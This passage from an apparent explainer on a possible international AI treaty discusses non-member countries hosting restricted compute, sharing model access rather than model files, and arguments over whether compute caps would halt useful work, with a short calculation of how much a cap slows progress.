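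Countries outside the treaty could host forbidden work. Chinese companies already rent computing in Malaysia, and an agreement between two governments would not bind a third. Daley accepts that a working system would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. Members could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out and offer benefits to those that joined. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* points out that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and suggests sharing safe uses of AI in the same way. Members should share access to a model over the internet rather than hand over the model file, which the recipient could copy or retrain. Some countries might still reject a treaty that preserved the American and Chinese lead.

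The remaining objection is that limits on AI could stop useful work. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", though he adds that it needs watching, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that time is what researchers need most to keep AI under control, and that the two governments could help provide it. Delaying a model would do harm if that model would have sped up the search for a medicine. But under most proposals people could keep using existing models, and an agreement that only required warnings would delay very little.

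By itself, a cap on computing would slow AI progress but not halt it. The compute used to train the leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, developers gain as much each year as they would from 15 times more compute. If compute were capped at today's level and research continued at the same pace, they would still gain as much each year as from three times more compute, which is about 40% of the previous rate on a logarithmic scale. A cap would therefore sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than a complete halt, but it would only postpone a dangerous model unless governments kept lowering the limit or also restricted research.
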